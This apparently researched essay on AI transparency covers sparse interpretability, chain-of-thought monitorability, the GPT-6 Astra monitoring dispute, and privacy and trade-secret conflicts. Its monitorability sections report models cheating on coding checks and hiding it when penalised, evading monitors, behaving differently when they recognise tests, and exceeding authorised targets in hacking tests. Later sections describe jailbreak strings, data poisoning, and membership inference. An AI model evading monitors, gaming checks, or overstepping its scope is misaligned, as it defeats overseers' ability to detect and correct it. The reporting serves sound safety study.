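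Another circuit determined how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The team predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as a dense model of similar ability. A developer with a fixed budget who chooses a sparse model will therefore get a much less capable one.

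Gao and colleagues also plotted a Pareto frontier between circuit size and prediction quality. When they held the total number of weights constant, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Adding weights while keeping the same number in use made circuits smaller and predictions better, so the trade-off can be improved. However, the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of weights in use, and it considers sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

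Even these small models are far from fully explained. The team measured interpretability by circuit size and worked out by hand how only three circuits operate. It chose those three because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and found that a substantial fraction of the weights in use could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

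Developers might train a sparse model alongside a dense one and translate between their internal states. They could then run the dense model, which needs less compute, and use the sparse one to explain its answers. In early tests, changing the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark also changed the dense model's answer in the expected direction. But the explanation would again come from a second model, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations would apply.

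### When to expect a loss of accuracy

Requiring a model to be explainable will probably reduce its accuracy when the inputs together nearly determine the answer but mean little individually, as with pixels. Little or no loss is likely when each input has a plain meaning and the outcome depends heavily on chance, as with loan repayment or hospital readmission. The loss also grows as the model is required to be easier to read. For example, an additive model with 50 curves may be as accurate as an opaque model where a five-line scoring list would not be.

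For tabular data, a developer can check whether a readable model is less accurate by training the best readable and the best opaque model they can on the same data. Small differences are hard to measure, though. If the two models disagree on 10% of cases, a test on 1,000 cases measures the difference in their accuracy with a margin of error of about two percentage points, and detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 100,000 cases. Many hospitals and lenders will never have enough data to show that the opaque model is slightly better. If they choose it anyway, they lose the ability to inspect the model in return for a gain in accuracy that they can't detect.

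## Language models: what readable reasoning costs in performance

Reading a reasoning model's chain of thought costs far less than training and running a weight-sparse transformer, because the model writes the text anyway. But the text is informative only under certain conditions, and to preserve them a developer may have to accept higher running costs or a slightly less capable model.

### Why a chain of thought can be informative

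A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. If a problem takes more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Sebastian Raschka, who has written a book on building reasoning models, gives the example of a model looking for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that their product is 25, and moves on to 3 and 7. The failed attempt is in the text because the model used it to find the answer.

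Developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. If the reward depends only on the result, a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says the company has therefore tried not to supervise the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from pressure to look good and partly to stop competitors from copying it. Pachocki accepts that a model may still have bad tendencies that it can act on without writing anything down.

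Another reason for optimism, given in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), was that models struggled to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. Models struggle less with this now than they did in 2025.

### What could make it less informative

Developers pay for every token a model writes, so they have a reason to reward short reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a model rewarded for brevity may compress its reasoning into a language more efficient than ordinary English, or omit whatever it doesn't need for the answer.

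Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks is riskier. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. Penalising the stronger model each time it is caught may teach it to cheat without saying so in its chain of thought.

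In an extreme test, Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because its chains of thought became much shorter. Some eventually consisted of a filler word such as "Weasel". In a second experiment, they penalised a model for mentioning three particular topics, including cheating. Monitorability declined in only one of 13 tests, and only slightly, perhaps because the topics seldom came up in training. Narrow mistakes in training may therefore do limited damage, though two experiments aren't enough to establish that. Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly, because a model that learns to write pleasing final answers may start to write its reasoning in the same way.

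Larger networks do more computation for each token, so they can solve more of a problem without writing out the steps. Some designs also let the model repeat part of its computation before it writes anything.

### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), published with the paper by Guan and colleagues, introduced 13 tests covering 24 environments, or sets of tasks. In each, a second model acts as the monitor and tries to infer something about the first model's behaviour.

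- Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed the principles that a correct solution could rely on, and the monitor has to find one of these solutions in the chain of thought.
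- Outcome tests use behaviour that OpenAI can verify separately. If a model passes the checks on an impossible programming task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to detect this.

OpenAI scored the monitor by multiplying its success rates on positive and negative cases, a measure that Xiong and colleagues later adopted. Plain accuracy would be misleading. If a model cheats on 1% of tasks, a monitor that always answers "no cheating" is right 99% of the time, but its score is 0 × 1 = 0.

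Hints create a further difficulty, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71%

of the matching answers, although nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor full marks on these cases if it flags at least 71% of them.

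Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, but the monitor did very badly on a test of whether models side with the user in personal disputes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest of the models compared. But all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the reasoning of related models.

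OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, for the models o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, it rose early and then stayed roughly level on average, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at this scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but acknowledged that two runs are little evidence and that larger ones might reduce it.

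One apparent decline in monitorability turned out to be noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team had kept every question on which an intervention seemed to have any effect. About half of the questions with no real effect pass that filter by chance. The team now uses some of a model's answers to select the questions and the rest to measure monitorability.

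The tests are also limited because each covers one aspect of behaviour, some are unrealistic, and models may recognise that they are being tested. When models behave better, the monitor also has fewer examples of misconduct to find.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI studied the effect of size by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. It found that a small model that reasons at length can perform as well as a large model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. This table uses invented figures to show what a developer would have to give up.

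| Choice | Tasks solved | Monitoring score | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, short reasoning | 80% | 0.45 | 1 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 80% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 83% | 0.60 | 3 |

A developer that switches from the large model with short reasoning to the small model solves as many tasks but pays three times as much for computing. For the same money, the large model with longer reasoning would perform three percentage points better than the small one. OpenAI calls both the extra computing and the lost performance a "monitorability tax."

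The real tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend. OpenAI also measured ability on mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects the models were trained on, and didn't account for the time users would spend waiting. Using the small model is presumably not an option for tasks it can't do however long it reasons.

Xiong and colleagues found a weak and inconsistent correlation between ability and monitorability. In one of their two models, better performance went with higher monitorability in mathematics but often with lower monitorability elsewhere. In the other, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in coding. Later training to follow instructions raised the best monitoring score from 0.42 to 0.57 in one model and from 0.54 to 0.64 in the other, although these versions had also trained for longer. Developers may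 therefore be able to recover some monitorability without using a smaller model. However, harder questions consistently produced reasoning that was harder to monitor, and both models were small, with only 1.5 and 4 billion weights.

### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs information through the same blocks more than once before it produces a token. The idea dates from at least 2018. Raschka explains it using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released in July 2026:

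1. The model turns the text so far into lists of numbers, one list for each token.
2. It passes these lists through 22 blocks, each with its own weights.
3. It feeds the results back into the first block and runs them through the same 22 blocks again.
4. It uses the final numbers to choose the next token, adds that token to the text and starts again.

The numbers that go back into the first block never become text. Researchers sometimes call such internal reasoning "neuralese".

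Looping mainly saves memory. Nanbeige performs 44 block steps per token but stores weights for only 22 blocks. About a quarter of its 3 billion weights lie outside the blocks, so a conventional model with 44 blocks of the same size would need about 5.25 billion. The looped model still takes about as much computation to run, because both models perform 44 block steps per token.

Estimates of how much computation looped models save vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports studies in which looped models matched conventional ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026, *SMELT*, in which looped and conventional models had roughly the same computation per token, number of weights and memory for earlier tokens. *SMELT* estimated that looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation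 to predict text equally well. On a $100 million training run, that would save roughly $7 million to $18 million, which is still a strong incentive to use looped models.

The effect on monitoring depends on the number of passes. Suppose a problem needs 440 block steps in sequence. A model that runs 22 blocks once per token has to produce at least 20 tokens, while a model that runs them twice needs only 10. But an ordinary model with 44 blocks also needs only 10, so looping twice hides no more reasoning than doubling the network's depth would. With 64 passes, the looped model could do all 440 steps before producing its first token. Developers can add passes without adding weights, and researchers have built a small model that can run 64 passes.

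Raschka points out that a looped model can still write a chain of thought, and that looping gives it more computation before each token. Kahn's claim that the final answer is such a model's only natural-language output is therefore too strong.

### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that part of the model used recurrent depth. OpenAI had not confirmed the design when Raschka wrote about it later that month, but he thought the report was probably right.

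OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Most of the decrease came from chains of thought that were shorter, and more often empty or nearly empty, so they often left out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, narrowed at longer reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

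Raschka suggests that short reasoning may be harmless, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. This probably explains part of the change, but not all of it. In one test, a patient's own guess at a diagnosis influenced Astra's answer, while the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it. Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol on this test even when their chains of thought were equally long. (Its final answers did mention the patient's opinion more often than Sol's.)

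The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra could solve much harder problems without written reasoning than earlier OpenAI models. According to a British minister's summary of the findings, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026), Astra's reasoning was also more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. Astra can sometimes avoid detection by monitors when told to.

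At the same time, Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

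The two sets of results are hard to combine. A monitor may raise fewer flags because a model misbehaves less or because its misbehaviour is harder to see. This is less of a problem for the test based on Hugging Face, because OpenAI can check directly whether the model went beyond its target. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In the AI Security Institute's own simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

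OpenAI defended the release by arguing that good alignment matters more than monitoring. This is right in principle, because a model that never misbehaves needs no monitor. But developers rely on monitoring partly to find out how well a model is aligned, so when a model is harder to monitor, the evidence for OpenAI's defence is also weaker.

### The dispute over the design

Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If a leading company adopts recurrent depth, competitors may copy it and add more passes. Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations had presented readable reasoning as a rare opportunity for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They asked developers to report on monitorability, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, and OpenAI did so for Astra.

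Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators had needed the agents' chains of thought to understand the Hugging Face attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to help create an industry standard.

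Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can do at most about twice as many sequential steps per token as a model from 2023, which is far from reasoning entirely in numbers. The statement leaves open whether Astra uses looping, because an ordinary network with twice as many blocks would also fit it. Some critics softened after the reply, and Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, called the clarification great news, according to *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI.

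Pachocki agreed that monitorability was declining but said the reasons did not depend on architecture. In his essay he gave three:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning.
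- Better pretraining lets models solve more problems without writing anything.

OpenAI's published evidence against a role for architecture covers less than his reply does. The Stack reported that the company was confident architecture hadn't caused the fall in monitorability. But the system card expresses "quite" high confidence only that architecture didn't cause the rise in controllability, which is a model's ability to change what its chain of thought contains when asked. The card doesn't rule out architecture as the cause of Astra's greater ability to work without a chain of thought, which is the effect one would expect from recurrent depth.

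Mowshowitz doubts that growing ability fully explains the decline, because it was larger than earlier trends had suggested. He also argues that Pachocki's explanation would be the worse news, because OpenAI could remove a harmful design from its next model but can't easily stop a more capable model from needing less written reasoning.

### Developments since October 2026

In November, a team that included Pachocki published a fuller analysis, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training data written by models can increase controllability. The team used reasoning without a chain of thought and controllability as imperfect proxies for monitorability, and concluded that more intelligent models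 will become harder to monitor. The analysis supports Pachocki's claim that the decline has causes besides architecture, but it also identifies architecture as a factor. It doesn't settle how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's decline.

Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (November 2026) argued that gains in capability must not reduce scrutiny. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests.

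No shared standard seems to have emerged by early December. OpenAI released most of its test data in April so that other developers could report comparable results, and promised to publish its own scores for as long as it relied on chains of thought for safety. With Astra, it added that it would not accept a further decline "beyond a limit", but didn't give the limit. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, has called for developers to agree on shared bounds. Without an agreement, a company that accepts the monitorability tax may lose customers to one that does not.

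A standard could restrict the design, for example by capping the number of steps a model can take before it writes a token. An inspector with access to the model could check the cap fairly easily, but it would not cover Pachocki's other causes. A minimum monitoring score would cover them, and would let developers use two passes if the reasoning stayed readable. But the score would depend on the choice of tests and on whether models behave normally during them. Using both the cap and the score seems better than relying on either alone.

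According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators extensive access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will assess both alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

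## Where openness conflicts with security, trade secrets and privacy

Outside evaluators can now examine parts of OpenAI's models that its customers never see. Companies limit access because information that helps an inspector find a fault may also help a rival copy the product or a stranger learn that someone was a hospital patient. Each conflict depends on who needs the information and what they would do with it.

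### Gaming and attacking a system

A lender that publishes its scoring rule shows applicants how to beat it. Suppose the rule adds points for keeping the same phone number for two years, because people who do tend to repay. Once applicants know this, anyone can claim to have had their number that long, and the claim stops predicting repayment. Points for low debt are harder to abuse if the lender checks the figures, because applicants can earn them only by owing less, which also makes them safer borrowers. Publication therefore does the most damage to rules based on weak proxies.

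Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, accept that designers may have to limit transparency to keep a system fair, and advise them to decide who should see what. But secrecy can also be unfair, because organised fraudsters can learn much of a secret rule by sending in hundreds of applications, which an honest applicant can't do.

A language model's weights help attackers most, because attackers can use them to calculate which change to a prompt most increases the chance of a forbidden answer. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of downloadable models to find strings of apparently meaningless characters that made the models answer harmful requests. Some strings also worked on commercial models with secret weights, so publishing one developer's weights can make another developer's model easier to attack.

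Cryptographers would call a system badly built if its safety depends on a secret design. They assume that an enemy knows everything except a short key, and they invite outsiders to attack their designs to find flaws early. This is a sound ideal, but nobody has yet built a language model that stays reliably safe once someone has its weights, and developers can't recall downloaded copies.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that outsiders could use information about training data sources to judge the risk of poisoning. But an attacker could use the same information to decide where to plant poisoned documents. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 such documents were enough to poison a model.

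### Why users see only summaries of a model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought is valuable to competitors because they can use it to train their own models. In this process, known as distillation, a competitor sends the model many questions, collects its reasoning and answers, and fine-tunes a second model on them.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how well training on another model's outputs works. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's R1, and the resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved 47.0%. In the same month, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Its score on that competition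 rose from 26.7% to 50.0% after less than half an hour of training on 16 chips.

A summary of a model's reasoning leaves out many of the steps that someone copying the model would want, though OpenAI hid the reasoning mainly for safety. Going into 2026, the main developers handled this differently.

| Developer | What users could see |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summaries for its commercial reasoning models; full reasoning for its downloadable gpt-oss models |
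| Anthropic | Full reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet; mostly summaries from Claude 4 onwards, with full access for some business customers on request |
| Google | Summaries, after it withdrew Gemini's raw reasoning from its developer tools in May 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Full reasoning, along with downloadable weights |

Users who see only a summary of a model's reasoning may miss a hint that influenced the answer, and summaries don't fully prevent copying. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In some exchanges, the accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. A copier can use this text to train a model to solve problems, even though it may not be Claude's real reasoning.

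Developers can look for such campaigns by monitoring requests, but this conflicts with users' privacy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual queries affects privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's training-data law took effect. In its complaint, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It claimed the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. The day after suing, the company published a short disclosure, which it said revealed no secrets.

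In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. xAI had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

The claim about speech came closer to succeeding. The judge thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and American governments can regulate commercial speech more freely than other speech. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but to get an injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

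Hattingh had doubted the trade-secret claim before the ruling. A company with a new way of filtering data, for example, could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), xAI has since argued on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals which data to collect. This is plausible if the company has to name an unusual archive it has licensed, but not if it can write "publicly available web pages". xAI's argument therefore depends on how much detail California can demand, which no court has settled.

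A federal appeals court heard xAI's challenge to California's AI disclosure law on 18 November 2026. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, but the panel seemed sceptical of xAI, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to disclose remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it temporarily. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws.

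Supporters of California's law sometimes overstate what it can do. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset because they could look inside it. (Rashkovich works for a group that filed a brief against the company.) Those researchers had the dataset's list of image links. California requires only a high-level summary, which would not have led them to the images, so the example supports much deeper access than the law requires.

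### Why copyright suits reward silence

Developers also fear giving evidence to people who might sue them. Orr argues that copyright suits have encouraged them to keep quiet about how they build datasets. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Liability therefore depended on where the books came from, and California's law requires developers to disclose the sources of their data.

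A developer that names a doubtful source of training data could lose a great deal and would gain little beyond a better transparency score, so developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to publish vague summaries. Confidential inspection partly avoids this problem. In several American lawsuits, the plaintiffs' experts have searched training data under court orders that restrict what they can disclose, but this only helps people who can afford to sue.

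### What a refused customer is entitled to know

Unlike the Californian public, an Austrian customer wanted to know about only one decision. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

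The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company in this position must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The court suggested that a company might meet the duty by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. The court also held that people have a right to an explanation of such decisions, contrary to Wachter and colleagues' reading of EU data protection law.

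If a company says that an explanation to a customer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation and decides how much the customer can see. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure.

This seems better than letting the company decide, since it has an obvious interest in the outcome. California's training-data law has no exception for trade secrets. Two American laws on catastrophic risks, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do exempt them, so the developer initially decides what to withhold. The European procedure can be slow, however. The Austrian court sent its questions in 2022, waited three years for an answer, and then still had to apply the ruling to the customer's case.

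### How explanations reveal a model

A company may have a point when it says that explanations give away its model. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom

2 × income − debt ≥ 65

with both amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10 scores only 50. The nearest passing case has an income of 36 and debts of 7, since 2 × 36 − 7 = 65.

The suggested changes, +6 and −3, have the same 2 to −1 ratio as the secret weights because the shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle. Someone who knows that the rule is a weighted sum and that the lender measured distance this way can work out the whole approval rule from one refusal. If the explanation changed only income, it would reveal a single point on the boundary, and someone trying to copy the rule would need two.

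Complicated models take far more explanations to copy than simple ones. But in 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that they could reconstruct models with far fewer requests from gradient explanations than from predictions alone.

### How explanations reveal the people in the data

An explanation can also reveal information about the people whose records were used to train a model. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic trained its model only on patients with HIV, confirming that a person's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

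Training makes a model more confident about the examples it learns from, so small changes to those examples often have little effect on its output. The model may be more sensitive to changes in a record it has never seen, and a gradient explanation measures this sensitivity. Reza Shokri and colleagues (2021) built an attack that calculated the variance of the gradients across a record's features and treated a low variance as a sign that the record was in the training data. The attack worked well on some datasets but did little better than guessing on others. Methods that explain a prediction by altering the input many times, such as LIME, leaked less information about the training data, probably because averaging over many altered inputs hides the details an attacker needs.

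Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues (2023) found that counterfactual explanations, which show what change would get a person a different answer, could also reveal whether that person was in the training data. Training tends to push examples away from the decision boundary, so a person from the training data may need a larger change, and the size of the change is a clue that they were included.

These attacks usually require the target's record, which limits who can carry them out, though an employer or insurer may already have much of it. Some explanations reveal other people's data without any attack. The readable model by Miftachov and colleagues, for instance, justifies a prediction by listing the most similar past patients. A doctor at the same hospital may be entitled to see those patients' records, but the patient receiving the prediction is not.

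### Differential privacy and its unequal cost

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding randomness to training. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one person's record, *M* the training procedure and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure satisfies the definition if

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, including someone's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.72. If an insurer had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding from the model that a person had been a patient when the person's record was absent, the chance when it was present could be at most about 11% or 27%, respectively. With ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, which guarantees almost nothing in the worst case, though real attacks usually do much less well than that.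 (In practice, most systems also allow a very small probability, called δ, that the limit fails.)

The usual method of private training limits how much any example can change the weights in one step, then adds random noise. Suppose a step uses 95 examples from a large group and 5 from a small one, caps each contribution at 1, and adds noise with a typical size of 5. The large group can contribute up to 95, which is 19 times the noise, while the small group can contribute at most 5, the same as the noise. The cap can also hurt the small group because examples that a model handles badly tend to call for the largest changes, which the cap reduces most.

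In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found this pattern in a program that guessed people's gender from their faces. Training it with differential privacy widened the accuracy gap between Black and white faces. Sanderson and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that differential privacy typically reduces accuracy only slightly on average but can reduce it much more for under-represented groups.

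Privacy protections may not inevitably reduce performance more for some groups than for others. Victor Petrén Bach Hansen and colleagues (2022) tested models trained with these protections on several tasks, including text classification. The protections widened the gaps between groups under ordinary training, but narrowed them when training focused on the group for which the model performed worst.

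How much performance a language model loses to differential privacy depends on when developers apply it. Xuechen Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that large pretrained models lost little performance when fine-tuned with differential privacy, but this protects only the fine-tuning data. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model that it had pretrained entirely with differential privacy. VaultGemma performed roughly as well as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

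Google set ε at 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each person. If someone's details appear in ten sequences, the limit on the combined effect is roughly e^20, or about 485 million, which is too high to offer any protection in practice. Private pretraining probably reduces performance most on rare facts and dialects, because the training data contains few examples of them, but there is much less evidence on this for language models than for classifiers.

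### Testing for bias without sensitive data

Privacy rules can also stop developers from checking the quality of their data. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in the hospital algorithm only because they knew the patients' race. EU data protection law forbids companies from processing information about people's ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies.

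Article 10 of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, but kept the strict necessity test. An organisation can use the exception only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

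Permission to use the data doesn't mean that people will provide them. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users and the model is wrong about 10% of its members. To measure that error rate to within two percentage points, a developer needs about

1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 864

people from the group. If only one user in five discloses their ethnicity, the developer has to ask about 86,400 users, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

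American lenders face a similar problem because they are generally barred from asking applicants about race, except for mortgages. Some analysts instead estimate race from surnames and addresses. These estimates can be wrong, and errors may be more common in some groups than in others. Estimating race also creates sensitive data about people who never agreed to provide it.

### Graded access

The usual reply to these conflicts is to give different people different access.

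| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public | Purpose, limits, general data sources and test results for different groups |
| A person affected by a decision | The main reasons for the result and what would have changed it |
| Auditors and outside evaluators | Records, staff, full reasoning and the model itself, in confidence |
| Regulators and courts | Anything they need to check the others' claims, including alleged trade secrets |

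Hattingh suggests that regulators could meet some of the public's interest in training data without full publication. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send queries to a model will miss faults they could find with access to its weights and documents. They proposed secure premises and legal agreements to limit leaks.

Under graded access, the public has to trust people whose evidence it can't see. That trust is harder to justify when the developer chooses the auditor or can edit the report, as OpenAI could in the Hugging Face inquiry. Regulators with legal powers are more independent, but they need staff who can understand what they receive. An office that stores several developers' secrets would also be an attractive target for thieves.

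Restricting access to approved inspectors also excludes people who might find problems by accident or out of curiosity. The researchers who discovered abuse material in the image dataset didn't need approval, because anyone could download its list of links. Inspectors working confidentially might have found the same images, but only if they had thought to look for them.

Graded access works least well for explanations given to individuals, because every refused customer may be entitled to one and customers can compare what they receive. A lender could give less detailed reasons, such as "debt too high". This would make its model harder to copy and its training data harder to probe, but would give applicants less to check or contest.

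## How the three goals help and hinder one another

A lender that gives vague reasons for a decision protects its model and its customers' records, but makes it harder to discover that faulty data led to the decision. Explanations can expose such faults, though they can also miss them. If the data are public, anyone can look for faults, but openness can also make the reason someone wants harder to find, or discourage developers from publishing data.

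### How an explanation exposed faulty data

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network and an older type of classifier that both recognised horses in the set's test images very well. They used a method that works backwards through a model and divides its output among the image's pixels.

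The resulting heat maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming their source. When the team cut out the tag, the older classifier's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When the team pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

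The photographs came from an automatic search of the website Flickr, where horse pictures often had copyright marks. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants in the PASCAL competition noticed this for years. The test pictures had the same marks, so high accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Researchers call such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was reading the questioner's posture. His correct answers therefore didn't show that he could count. The paper applies the same lesson to a recent method that describes a language model's internal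 state in words and then reconstructs the state from the description. A good reconstruction doesn't show how the model reached its output.

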